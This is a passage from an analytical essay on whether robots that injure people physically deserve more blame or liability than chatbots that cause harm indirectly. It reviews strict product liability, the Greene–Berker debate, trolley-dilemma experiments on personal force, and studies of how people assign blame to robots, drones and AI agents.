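Simonds said that nothing in *The Wagon Mound* affected strict liability. The classic American argument for strict liability comes from a California case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded and badly cut her hand. She could not identify anything the bottler had done wrong. Most of the judges allowed the jury to infer negligence from the explosion itself. Justice Roger Traynor agreed that she should win, but he thought the court should stop looking for negligence. In his view, a manufacturer that sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspection should be liable whenever a defect in the product injures someone.

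Traynor argued that manufacturers can anticipate some dangers and guard against them, while the public cannot. An injury may also overwhelm the victim, whereas a manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. Suppose one robot in ten thousand has a fault that causes an injury costing $2 million. Making the company pay adds $200 to the cost of each robot. It also gives the company a reason to spend up to $200 per robot on eliminating the fault, and no court has to decide whether leaving the fault in place was careless. Traynor added that victims can seldom find out what went wrong in the factory. He wrote the 1963 opinion in which the California Supreme Court adopted strict liability for defective products, in a case about a power tool that threw a piece of wood at its user's head.

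None of these reasons depends on how the product injured the victim. A chatbot company can also buy insurance and raise its prices, and its users know even less about its product than Escola knew about bottling. Someone who thinks direct harm is more blameworthy can also accept the argument. They might believe that the maker of a dangerous robot behaved worse than the maker of a dangerous chatbot, but still want both to compensate their victims in full.

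The main objection is that the victim must still show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. An exploding soda bottle is obviously defective, and a robot that hits someone it was designed to avoid is nearly as clear a case. It is much harder to say whether a chatbot that gives one bad answer among millions of good ones is defective. American courts often judge a product's design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced foreseeable risks, which brings back most of the negligence inquiry. The parties may even dispute whether software is a product, although it counts as one under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive.

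Dropping these requirements would make the rule too broad, since a knife manufacturer would have to pay for every stabbing. Traynor's reasons apply to both robots and chatbots, but the requirements will probably make it harder for victims of chatbots to win under the rule he proposed. The insurance argument may also be somewhat weaker for software, because an insurer can count how often a robot hits people but will struggle to estimate how often a chatbot's advice contributes to a suicide.

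### Greene, Berker and the moral weight of a push

Someone could accept all of this as law and still think that hurting a person by force is morally worse. The psychologist Joshua Greene has tried to undermine that view with variants of the trolley problem. In these, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone stops it with the body of a man standing on a footbridge. People approve of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor about twice as often as they approve of pushing him.

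Greene believes that an automatic emotional response drives the objection to pushing, and that such responses underlie deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best outcome. In his account, consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, rely on more deliberate reasoning. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) sets out what he considers the best version of Greene's argument. In this version, the emotional response is sensitive to whether a harm is "personal", which is a morally irrelevant factor. The intuitions it produces therefore have no real moral authority, unlike consequentialist intuitions.

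Berker objects that the argument depends entirely on the claim about irrelevance. No experiment can establish that claim, so accepting it requires a prior moral judgement. Given that judgement, the argument is just as strong without any reference to emotion or the brain. He also accuses Greene of switching between two meanings of "personal". A killer's closeness to his victim may be irrelevant, but Greene's early definition also covered starting a new threat that seriously injures someone, which is much less obviously irrelevant. Finally, Berker points out that consequentialist intuitions could be unreliable too, for instance because they don't reflect the fact that a benefit to one person does not compensate another.

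In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, a reply he described as a work in progress, Greene (2010) accepts that his argument needs a moral premise but denies that this makes the science irrelevant. He compares it to research showing that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. That research cannot show that race ought to be irrelevant, but it shows anyone who already thinks so that some of those decisions are unfair. Similarly, the trolley experiments show that personal force affects people's judgements, and hardly anyone would defend personal force as a moral reason. Greene also responds to the charge that he switches meanings. He says his later experiment isolates personal force by comparing pushing the man with a pole to dropping him with a switch right beside him, and he doubts that any other difference between those cases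 could matter morally.

Greene's reply about consequentialism is less convincing. He argues that consequentialist reasoning cannot be the source of the error, because someone who only counts deaths gets the same number whether the man is pushed or falls through a trapdoor. This shows that consequentialists avoid this particular mistake, but it does not answer Berker's complaint that they may be ignoring other things that matter.

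For robots and software, what Greene and Berker agree on is more useful than their dispute. Berker says that no reasonable philosopher thinks it matters whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance. Greene is right that without experiments people might not notice that force influences their judgments, but experiments alone cannot show that this influence is a mistake, as Berker rightly argues.

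Greene's argument does not address De Grey's question of whether anyone acted freely between the first act and the injury, because the man on the footbridge has no chance to refuse whether he is pushed or dropped through a trapdoor. It also gives no reason to treat a crushed hand like an emptied bank account, since a blow from a robot arm involves no personal force from anyone's muscles.

### Why almost everyone feels the difference

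If the route does not matter, why it seems to matter needs explaining, and Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer offer an evolutionary explanation in passages that Berker quotes. For most of human history, people could hurt one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so humans evolved a fast emotional reaction to that sort of violence. Killing with a switch is too recent to trigger it. Greene compares such reactions to the automatic settings on a camera, which work well for familiar scenes but not for new ones. People cannot turn these reactions off, so pushing the man can still feel worse than using the switch, even to someone who has concluded that it is not.

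Berker replies that consequentialist intuitions also evolved, so an evolutionary origin cannot discredit only the others. That is a good reply to an argument about which intuitions to trust, but the evolutionary explanation of the feeling could still be correct. However, it fits robots and chatbots rather awkwardly. Early humans never encountered industrial robots, so a moving machine would have to trigger a reaction that evolved for human attackers. People have presumably talked one another into danger for as long as they have had language, so a chatbot's encouragement is in some ways a more familiar threat than a robot's movement.

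Alternatively, people may use directness as a rule of thumb, because whoever is closest to an injury can usually foresee and stop it, and someone many steps removed usually cannot. The rule works well enough for individuals but can fail badly for companies. A chatbot company with records of millions of conversations may know more precisely how often its product encourages self-harm than a robot maker knows how often its sensor misses a person. If the rule explains why people feel that direct harm deserves more blame, that feeling should weaken when they learn what each company knew and could have prevented. If it doesn't, defenders of foreseeability will have to say that nearly everyone is mistaken.

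## Whether physical force changes moral judgement of people

Psychologists often compare the footbridge dilemma with the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. In the switch dilemma, they can save the five by hitting a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people approve of hitting the switch but not of pushing the man, although each action kills one person to save five.

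The two stories also differ in what the agent intends, so this doesn't yet show that people object to the force of the push. The man on the bridge dies as a means of stopping the trolley, while the person on the side track dies as a side effect, since the plan would still work if the track were empty. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on such dilemmas, notes that researchers have attributed the gap to physical contact even though intention could also explain it. To separate the two explanations, psychologists had to write new versions of the stories that changed one feature at a time.

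### Hands, poles and trapdoors

In *Pushing moral buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues tested the effect of personal force, meaning force from the agent's own muscles. Shooting someone does not involve personal force, because an explosion drives the bullet. Pulling a lever that drops a weight on someone does not either, because gravity supplies the force.

Participants in Experiment 1a were recruited in public places in New York and Boston and paid $3 each. Each read one version of the footbridge story, in which a bystander called Joe can stop the trolley with the body of a workman wearing a heavy backpack. They then rated how morally acceptable it would be for Joe to do this on a nine-point scale.

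| Version | Joe is near the workman | Joe touches him | Joe's muscles move him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Push with a pole | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nearby switch opens a trapdoor | Yes | No | No |
| Remote switch opens a trapdoor | No | No | No |

Each version differs from the next in only one column. Using a pole instead of bare hands made no reliable difference (p = 0.23), and moving the switch further away didn't either (p = 0.74). Here p is the chance of a gap at least that large if the feature had no effect. But people rated pushing with the pole as less acceptable than using the nearby switch (p = 0.006). The average ratings were 0.40 standard deviations apart (d = 0.40), which is a modest difference. A randomly chosen person who read about the switch would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read about the pole about 61 per cent of the time.

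Greene and colleagues also worried that participants might be judging a more realistic version of the story, in which a falling man would probably not stop a trolley. They asked participants how likely Joe's action was to turn out worse than the story said. Those who thought this more likely gave lower ratings, but force still affected ratings after the analysis controlled for these expectations.

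Experiment 1b used a different story, in which a speedboat must shed weight to reach five drowning swimmers, and its passenger cannot swim. On a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory", 91 online volunteers rated the action 2.28 on average when the agent pushed the passenger out by hand and 2.33 when he used an oar. Ratings averaged 3.30 when he accelerated so that the passenger tumbled off the back. Contact again made no difference, and the effect of force was larger than in the first experiment (d = 0.69), though this estimate is rough because each version had only about 30 people.

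These results changed the interpretation of an earlier finding. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) had 332 visitors to a research website rate pairs of stories that differed in whether the agent touched the victim. Participants rated contact as worse in all six pairs, and the difference was reliable in five. The effect was largest in the footbridge and speedboat pairs (d = 0.62 in each) and ranged from 0.07 to 0.30 in the other four. The footbridge pair compared a push with a lever, so it varied muscular force as well as touch. Greene and colleagues concluded that the apparent effect of contact was actually an effect of force.

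Cushman and colleagues asked people to explain why they had rated paired stories differently. When the stories differed in whether the harm involved physical contact, 60 per cent of the explanations could account for the ratings, but in 13 per cent the participant now said that there was no moral difference between the two stories. The researchers describe participants as able to state the contact principle, that harm caused through physical contact is morally worse, but "relatively unwilling to endorse it as morally valid". So some people judge harm by touch more harshly even though they don't think touch should matter.

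Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin (2012) argue in *Moral Kinematics* that people may see pushing someone with a pole as contact, just as kicking someone while wearing a shoe is contact. If so, comparing the pole with a push by hand could not reveal an effect of touch, because both involve it. This is a reasonable objection to the finding about contact, but it leaves the finding about force mostly intact. The nearby switch involves neither contact nor muscular force, so if the pole counts as contact, both may contribute to the difference between the pole and the switch.

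### Force and intention together

In all four versions of Experiment 1a, Joe uses the workman's body as a means. Experiment 2a tested whether force still matters when the death is a side effect. Each participant read one of four stories.

In the first story, Joe diverts the trolley onto a side track that loops back towards the five people, and the body of a man on the loop stops it. Joe uses the man as a means but applies no personal force. In the second, a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley, so the man's death is a side effect. The other two stories put the man on a narrow footbridge between Joe and the switch that will save the five. In one, Joe runs for the switch and knocks the man off the bridge as a side effect. In the other, he deliberately pushes the man out of the way to reach the switch.

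Participants rated the deliberate push as less acceptable than each of the other three actions (p = 0.004, 0.02 and 0.0006), which did not differ reliably from one another. Running into the man involves contact and muscular force, and Joe knows that it will kill him, but participants found it about as acceptable as diverting the trolley.

Greene and colleagues then checked the pattern against 19 of the stories from the 2006 study. When the death was a means, the average rating was 2.92 with personal force and 3.58 without it. When the death was a side effect, the averages were 4.53 with force and 4.25 without, so force if anything made the act look slightly better, but the difference was not reliable. This is weaker support than the experiment because only three of the stories combined force with harm as a means, and the effect of force in that comparison only just reached the usual threshold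 for significance (p = 0.05).

The category of intended harm is also less clear than it looks. Joe needs to push the man aside, but he doesn't need the man to be hurt. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that someone could say the same about the original footbridge case, where Joe needs the man's body in front of the trolley but not his death. Experiment 2a most clearly compares a deliberate push with a collision that Joe foresees.

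Factors other than physical force also make such acts seem wrong. In Experiment 1a's two trapdoor versions, people rated using a switch to drop a man onto the tracks at about 5 out of 9, much the same as deliberately pushing a man aside by hand in Experiment 2a. Greene and colleagues suggest that people may see the drop as an additional intentional harm. They also suggest that the deliberate push may seem less bad than the usual footbridge push because Joe does not use the man to stop the trolley.

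### Directness without anyone's muscles

In 2002 Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron found that people prefer indirect to direct harm even when the outcome is the same. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (Ziano, Wang and colleagues, 2021) repeated part of that work with two of the original stories.

One of the two stories involves harm through software. A man who runs the computer database that allocates organ transplants wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next liver, which is against the rules. He can lower the patient's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. Either way, the patient loses the liver because of a few keystrokes. In the other story, a zookeeper fighting a parasite can poison the animals in which it breeds, wiping out five species, or poison the parasites with something that also wipes out five species. Poisoning the animals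 is more direct, but it also makes their deaths a means of fighting the parasite, so the transplant story is the cleaner test of directness.

The original study, with 54 people and eight stories, found a fairly large preference for indirect harm (d = 0.70). Ziano and colleagues found a weaker preference among 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans recruited online. Among the Americans, the effect was 0.24 for the transplant story and 0.36 for the zoo story. The average and spread of their answers about the transplant imply that about 55 per cent thought the two options equally wrong, 30 per cent thought the direct one worse and 15 per cent thought the indirect one worse.

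This shows that directness can affect judgement even without a body or physical force. If people judge a robot's maker more harshly than a chatbot's, the difference need not come from personal force.

The experiments by Iliev and colleagues involve motion and physical force, but the agents are animated shapes. Participants watched films of a planet where Cylinders and Cones live among Fireballs, which kill Cones but are harmless to Cylinders. In each clip, a Cylinder's behaviour leads to a Cone touching a Fireball and dying. Nobody benefits from the death, so the clips resemble accidents or assaults more than the trolley stories do.

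In the first experiment, 22 students compared eight clips in pairs. They thought it worse for the Cylinder to act on the Cone than on the Fireball in 57 per cent of the relevant comparisons, and worse to set a stationary object moving than to redirect a moving one in 59 per cent. Both figures are only slightly above chance. Preferences were stronger in the second experiment, which had 16 students. Participants judged the Cylinder that used more force to be worse 76 per cent of the time, and the one that stayed in contact longer 92 per cent of the time. For example, 84 per cent thought it worse to push a Cone uphill than along flat ground, although the Cone died either way.

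One pair of clips compared motion with contact. In one, the Cylinder moved out of the way of an oncoming Cone, which continued into a Fireball. In the other, the Cylinder stayed still and the Cone bounced off it into the Fireball. Although the first Cylinder touched nothing, 81 per cent of participants thought it had behaved worse. A Cylinder has no muscles, so these judgements cannot literally depend on muscular force. But the films introduced the shapes as inhabitants of a planet, and participants may have taken extra effort as a sign of a stronger wish to kill.

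The researchers doubt that inferred motives fully explain the results, because some of the same effects appeared in a third experiment that stated what the agent intended. In that experiment, 120 students compared written dilemmas, and 61 per cent thought it worse to act on a stationary victim than on a moving one. The agent's job mattered much more. In 86 per cent of the comparisons that included an army officer who sacrificed a soldier, participants preferred the officer's decision. The usual difference between the switch and footbridge cases disappeared when the agent was the officer.

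### The replication in 45 countries

Greene's participants were mostly Americans, and some of the groups were small. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the main comparisons with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they sorted into Eastern, Southern and Western groups. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand.

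Their main analysis left out 80.6 per cent of these people. About half of the full sample already knew about dilemmas of this kind, and many others failed an attention check or found the material confusing. That left 1,569 people for the trolley test of force and 1,426 for the speedboat test. Force made the sacrifice less acceptable in every group and in both stories, with these values of d:

| Countries | Trolley | Speedboat |
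|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Western | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Excluding so many people could have distorted the results, but the effect of force remained when the researchers included everyone. They also found no evidence that contact mattered, but they used the same comparison between a hand and a pole, so the same objection applies. The speedboat results are not fully independent of the trolley results, because the same people answered both, always in the same order. Still, the results are strong evidence that the basic effect is real and not peculiar to Americans. They don't establish that it is universal, because participants were on average 26 years old and mostly educated people with internet access.

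The evidence is more mixed on whether force matters more when the harm is intended. Bago and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypothesis of an effect with how well they fit the hypothesis of none, and they required a factor above 10. In Western countries the factor was about 150 billion for the trolley and 222 for the speedboat, clear evidence that force mattered more when the harm was intended. The results were inconclusive in Southern countries, where the factors were 9.4 and 0.4, and in Eastern countries, where they were 0.6 and 0.4. The researchers had estimated that they needed 1,800 people in each group, but for the trolley story they had only 690 in the Southern group and 323 in the Eastern one. When no one was excluded, the evidence was also strong in Eastern countries, but only for the trolley.

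Other research supports the broad pattern. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three trolley dilemmas. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that people in every country ranked the three in the same order, but that people in Eastern countries were less willing to accept any sacrifice than people in Western ones. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, revised 46 dilemmas to make them more consistent and again found that personal force and intention affected judgement, separately and in combination.

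### When people do the pushing themselves

Participants in all of these studies judged acts they did not carry out themselves. Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating Moral Actions*, tried to make the push feel real. They built the back of a large man out of foam and silicone, dressed it and warmed it with heated wiring. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset that showed them standing behind the man on the footbridge. If they pushed the sculpture hard enough, it fell, and the virtual man fell off the bridge.

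Of the 25 people who faced the sculpture, 14 pushed it. In an earlier study by the same group, 19 of 30 people pushed the virtual man with a joystick. Only 3 of another 30, who read the story instead, said that pushing him would be acceptable, and the same proportion said they would do it.

The joystick is the more useful comparison for the question of force. With a joystick, a computer moves the victim, whereas the sculpture requires a real shove against something that feels like a person. If muscular force strongly deterred people, fewer should have pushed the sculpture than used the joystick. Slightly fewer did (56 per cent against 63 per cent), but the difference was not reliable, and with groups this small, a difference of 20 percentage points could easily go undetected. The joystick group had also taken part at a different time. A voice told everyone wearing the headset that if they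 were going to push, they should do it now, which may have encouraged some of them to act.

In another experiment, 20 students answered 15 dilemmas by moving a robotic arm that resisted them like a soft object. They chose to harm one person for the sake of several 54 per cent of the time. Another 20 students typed their answers. They called the harm acceptable 33 per cent of the time and said they would do it 41 per cent of the time. Every dilemma involved personal force in both groups, so the experiment compares acting with judging and does not isolate the effect of force. The results suggest that what people say about a push poorly predicts what they would do in a simulation.

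### What this implies for machines

Like the gun and the trapdoor, a robot arm does not involve personal force, because its force comes from a motor. Neither does a chatbot or a program that sets a drug pump too high. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect that people will judge the robot's maker more harshly than the software's. Even someone steering a robot by remote control is in the same position as Joe at the switch. A machine that adds a motor's strength to a worker's own push would be a harder case, and none of these stories includes one.

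Most robot injuries are also unintended. In Experiment 2a, force made no reliable difference even when Joe knew he would cause a death, so it seems unlikely to matter more when nobody expected the injury. This extrapolation is tentative because only about 70 people read each footbridge version in that experiment, and the evidence from Eastern and Southern countries is inconclusive. The effect might well appear if a company built a robot to strike trespassers, but the force would still come from a motor rather than a person.

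Most of these studies also measure whether people find an act acceptable, not how much blame they think someone deserves. Someone might think that Joe must not push the workman but hardly blame him if he does, because he is trying to save five lives. Someone might also think it acceptable to sell a warehouse robot but still blame the maker when a neglected sensor fails. Unlike the injury in Joe's case, an accidental injury seldom saves five other people. The films of Cylinders and Cones avoid that trade-off, but their viewers said only which behaviour was worse.

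A motor's force might still affect people's judgements as muscular force does, but existing theories make different predictions. Greene and colleagues suggest that a mental system for planning one's own movements rejects any plan to achieve harm by muscular force. A robot's motor would presumably not trigger this system. Iliev and colleagues think that people trace physical quantities such as motion from their source to the victim, in which case a motor could count. Cushman and Young (2011) argue that contact changes moral judgement by changing what people think about cause and intention. A motor would then matter only if it made the company seem more like the cause of the injury or more likely to have intended harm. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguish an aversion to the act itself from a reaction to the victim's suffering. If people condemn harm because of the suffering, they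 should react the same way to a hand crushed by a motor as to one crushed by a falling weight.

Researchers do not always distinguish between muscular force and force supplied by a machine. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* includes a dilemma with two versions. In one, a driver can swerve into an old woman, and in the other, into a scaffold that collapses and kills her. The researchers treat the first version as the personal one and expect people to find swerving less appropriate in it. But the car's engine supplies the force in both, and the versions differ in whether the car or the scaffold hits her. A difference in people's answers would therefore be evidence for an effect of directness rather than of muscular force.

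A fair test would vary only the source of the force. Suppose a fault in warehouse software causes a steel gate to pin a worker to the floor, and nobody has a chance to stop it. In one version a motor drives the gate down, while in another the software releases a catch and the gate falls under its own weight. Asking participants how much blame the maker deserves in each version would show whether the motor matters. If they blamed the maker more for the driven gate, replacing the gate with a robot arm would show whether the machine's body adds to the blame.

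Even that would not show that people treat a motor's force like a person's own physical force. Personal force has its clearest effect when the harm is intended, so the difference in blame between the motor-driven gate and the falling one should be larger if the maker designed the gate to come down on intruders. The extra blame would also have to fall on the maker. Participants might instead attribute the force to the machine and judge it more harshly, but think no worse of the people who built it.

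## Whether a machine's body changes who is blamed

Research on blame for machines began by comparing machines with people, and most experiments still do. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a body, because people and robots differ in almost every other way too. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) asked 316 people online to judge a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants were more likely to think the robot should make the sacrifice, and they blamed it more than the human when it didn't. They blamed the human more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing.

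Malle's group later named this pattern the human-robot asymmetry. It concerns which of two choices people blame more, so it could appear even if people blamed robots no more overall than computer programs. Researchers had to compare machines with one another to find out whether a machine's body affects blame.

### Four agents in one coal mine

In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz varied the agent in a story about a runaway train. The train is carrying four miners and will hit a wall. The agent, which is checking the rail system, can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. Some participants read about a repairman, some about a repair robot and some about an artificial intelligence that watches the mine through cameras. Drawings showed the AI as a stationary machine and the robot as either mechanical or humanoid. The text was the same for both robots,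 so only the drawings distinguished them.

In the first experiment, 633 people used a slider to rate how much blame the agent deserved. When the story used neutral wording, they gave the mechanical robot an average of 31.4 for letting the train run on and 24.0 for diverting it. They gave the repairman 27.8 and 47.9. Like the repairman, the humanoid robot and the AI drew more blame for diverting the train. The asymmetry disappeared when the story used the phrase "direct the train toward the single miner", although that describes the same event.

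Malle and Scheutz tentatively concluded that people find this kind of sacrifice more acceptable from a robot than from a human, but only if the robot looks mechanical. The evidence that looks matter is weak. Judgments of the mechanical robot differed reliably from those of the human repairman (p = 0.014) and judgments of the humanoid did not, but the difference between the two robots was not itself reliable (p = 0.11).

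A second experiment, with 941 people, used the same story and did not reproduce the asymmetry. A third, with 423 people, replaced the switch with a chute that drops a heavy cart onto the tracks to slow the train. The table shows how many more points of blame people gave each agent for acting than for doing nothing. A negative number means they blamed the agent more for doing nothing.

| Experiment | Human | Robot |
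|---|---|---|
| First (switch, neutral wording) | 20.1 | −7.4 (mechanical) |
| Second (switch) | 18.1 | 13.4 (mechanical) |
| Third (chute, text only) | 30.7 | 0 (no picture) |
| Third (chute, with picture) | 17.7 | −5.1 (mechanical) |

The third experiment supports the first less firmly than it appears to. The researchers report p = 0.031 for the text-only version, but that matches a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.06. The version with pictures gave p = 0.08. Together, the experiments, with nearly 2,000 participants, make it plausible that people judge mechanical robots by a somewhat different standard, but the effect is small and doesn't always appear.

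These results don't look like an effect of having a body. The AI and the humanoid robot both followed the human pattern, and only the mechanical robot differed. If having a body were what mattered, the two robots should have resembled each other and differed from the AI. Malle and Scheutz had expected the AI to differ most from the human. They suspected that most people had no mental picture of "an AI" and judged it by what would be right or wrong for anyone.

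### A drone and an AI without a body

*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, compares a machine that flies with one that has no body. Its story follows the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky*. The military is about to fire a missile to kill terrorists who are planning a suicide bombing when a child enters the area it would hit. Commanders have approved the strike, and a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI makes the final decision to launch or cancel it.

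Among the first study's 720 participants, those who accepted that a machine could make a moral decision blamed the drone and the AI about equally (p = 0.40) and were about equally likely to call their decisions wrong. Compared with both machines, they blamed the human pilot relatively more for cancelling and less for launching. The similar results for the drone and the AI don't rule out a modest effect of the drone's body. After exclusions, fewer than 300 people had judged either machine, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

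The researchers attribute the pilot's results to his place in a chain of command, an explanation that does not involve bodies. They argue that the chain of command gave him an excuse for launching and made cancelling harder to justify. Participants in the later studies thought that the human, the drone and the AI were equally obliged to launch, so different expectations could not explain the difference in blame. When the researchers used the word "autonomous" only at the drone's first mention, the gap between drone and pilot was no longer reliable. People may therefore have been reacting to how independent the drone seemed, although a gap can be reliable in one study and not in the next without having shrunk.

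*Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?* also compares a machine that has a body with one that may not. It reports that people blamed a humanoid robot less than either a human or an "automated system" for the same choices. The dilemmas included deaths that were side effects and deaths that were means to an end. If bodies attracted blame, one would expect the opposite result. The finding also conflicts with the mine experiments, in which people treated the humanoid much like the human.

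### People who refuse to blame a machine

The finding that people blamed the drone and the AI equally depends on whom the researchers counted. They excluded everyone whose explanations denied that the machine could be a moral agent, for instance by calling it "merely programmed". This removed 51 per cent of the people who read about the drone but only 29 per cent of those who read about the AI.

Most of these people had given the machine little or no blame. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone who accepted the premise gave each machine 50 points and everyone who rejected it gave zero. The average across all participants would be 35.5 points for the AI and 24.5 for the drone, even though the people willing to blame machines blamed both equally.

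The mine experiments don't show the same preference. In the third, when the story came with a picture, 45 per cent of participants rejected the AI as a target of blame, against 26 per cent for the robots. In the first two, the rate of rejection did not vary with the type of machine. Having a body was therefore associated with more rejection in one study, less in another and no difference in two more. Perhaps people thought of a drone as an aircraft that someone flies by remote control, and saw the stationary AI in the mine as just another piece of equipment. If so, rejection depended on whether the machine resembled a familiar tool, regardless of whether it moved.

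These refusals matter because people who won't blame the machine may blame someone else. Malle and Scheutz report that in their earlier studies, between 25 and 35 per cent of participants either said the robot lacked moral capacities or held its programmers responsible. A body that makes people less willing to blame the machine could therefore increase the blame on its maker. The mine and missile experiments can't confirm this, because participants rated only the agent that made the decision.

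### Seeming to decide for itself

A body might affect blame only because it makes a machine seem to have a mind. On this explanation, people blame whatever seems to have agency, the psychologists' term for the mental abilities involved in acting, such as planning, setting goals and self-control. A robot that moves around on its own may seem to have agency, but so may a program that chooses its own methods.

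In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) used 24 short descriptions of accidents to test whether people blame a machine more when it is described as an autonomous robot. In one, a worker is repairing a conveyor belt when a metal rod that a machine is moving along the production line impales his shoulder. Half the time the description called the machine "an autonomous fabrication robot" and half the time "a fabrication machine", with nothing else changed. On seven-point scales, 145 participants rated robots 0.27 points higher than machines for agency and 0.29 points higher for blame. In a second study with 143 people, the differences were 0.30 and 0.35. Participants thought robots and machines were equally incapable of feeling anything, so a perceived capacity to feel could not explain the extra blame.

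In the statistical analysis, perceived agency accounted for about half of the extra blame. But the first two studies measured agency without experimentally controlling it, and the label changed two things at once, since one version was both "autonomous" and a "robot". The blame measure also included a question about whether the machine caused the accident, so someone who thought the robot played a larger causal role would score higher on blame even without thinking it deserved more criticism.

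In their third study, Dawtry and Callan addressed the first problem by varying the machine's abilities directly. They told 282 people about an armed humanoid robot whose gun goes off during a raid, after which a wounded girl dies. One version of the robot had advanced sensors and needed little human oversight, while the other was more basic. Participants saw more agency in the advanced robot (4.24 against 3.15) and blamed it more (3.53 against 2.95). Both robots were armed humanoids that fired in the same circumstances, so having a body cannot explain the difference. A perceived mind might not explain it either, because a robot that can recognise people has less excuse for shooting the wrong person.

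In both studies that asked about people as well as machines, blame for the people hardly changed. Participants blamed the manager responsible for safety as much when the accident involved a "robot" as when it involved a "machine". They also blamed the officer who ordered the raid and the operator who deployed the robot about as much whichever robot was involved, and far more than they blamed the robot itself. They rated each party separately, so they could blame the robot more without blaming anyone else less. None of the studies asked about the manufacturer.

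*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence against the agency explanation. In its videos, a humanoid robot called Nao tells the mine story as its own experience and admits that it left the switch alone and four people died. In one version it reports the facts, and in the other it says it feels guilty, looks down and turns its eyes blue. The body is the same in both, but 108 Americans saw more agency in the emotional robot (5.08 against 3.95 out of seven), and 106 Dutch participants reacted similarly.

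That is a much bigger difference in agency than Dawtry and Callan produced by changing a label. Yet perceived agency did not predict blame in either group, as it should have if agency drives blame. The two findings may be compatible, because a robot that apologises might seem both more capable and easier to forgive, and the two effects could cancel out. Still, it isn't safe to assume that everything that makes a robot seem more like a person will also increase the blame it gets.

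People may also care more about what the agent knew than about what kind of thing it is. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 people about Jarvis, which manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was described as a human employee, a company or a robot. The researchers predicted that people would judge the human most harshly and the robot least, but ratings of how wrong the action was did not differ reliably between the three (p = 0.76). Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution made a large difference. The robot's body hardly matters in this story, because the harm reaches people through their water.

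### Creepy robots and robots in the room

Some robots unsettle people because they look almost but not quite human, an effect known as the uncanny valley. Earlier research found that people judged decisions by human-looking robots as less moral than the same decisions by people or by plainly mechanical robots. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited (2023)* tested this by showing each of 624 participants a full-body photograph of a human or one of four robots next to a series of dilemmas, including the footbridge case. Participants rated how moral the agent's decisions were.

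People condemned a decision to sacrifice someone for the greater good more strongly when a creepy robot made it, and were more approving when a creepy robot refused. One of the creepy robots scored about the same for perceived mind as two less creepy ones, so perceived mind alone did not explain the unease. The effect disappeared in a second study that replaced photographs of the agents with simple symbols of their faces.

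This study is better evidence than the mine drawings that a machine's looks can influence moral judgement. But it only compares different bodies, with no bodiless version. Participants also rated whether the decision was moral, not how much blame the robot deserved. People might criticise the maker of a creepy robot more, but for its unpleasant design rather than any harm it caused.

People may also blame a robot differently when they meet it than when they read about it. Lee and colleagues repeated their experiment in a laboratory, where 106 people sat alone in front of the Nao. According to the abstract, these people were unwilling to blame or punish the robot. But the researchers found only that perceived mind did not predict blame or punishment in the laboratory. They did not test whether people blamed the robot less there than online, where blame was also low, at 3.13 out of seven among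 the Americans and 2.59 among the Dutch. The laboratory participants had also met the experimenters, which might have made them more polite about the robot. The experiment therefore does not show whether a robot's physical presence changes how much people blame it.

### Older results and newer ones

These comparisons of machine bodies all predate 2025, and the mine experiments predate public chatbots by several years. If Malle and Scheutz were right that people in 2016 had no clear picture of an AI, their results for the AI are now mainly of historical interest. Someone who reads "artificial intelligence" in 2026 may well imagine a particular chatbot they have used. The share of people who refuse to blame a program could also have risen or fallen.

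Most of the newer studies are about other questions. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people in total. The participants read stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. People put more blame on whichever agent broke a norm (a standard of proper conduct), and this effect was the same for humans and machines. In the third study, more blame for one agent meant less for the other. This seems to conflict with Dawtry and Callan's finding that blame for managers stayed constant, but those managers were responsible for supervision, whereas both agents in Meier, Wylie and Laham's stories helped to cause the harm.

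If blame follows broken norms, a body would matter only when it changes what people expect. People might expect a warehouse robot to stop for anyone in its way but have no settled idea of when a chatbot should end a conversation. They would then blame the robot more than the chatbot, but the gap would shrink as expectations of chatbots became clearer. This account could also fit the human-robot asymmetry, since participants in the 2015 study expected the robot to make the sacrifice and blamed it for failing to.

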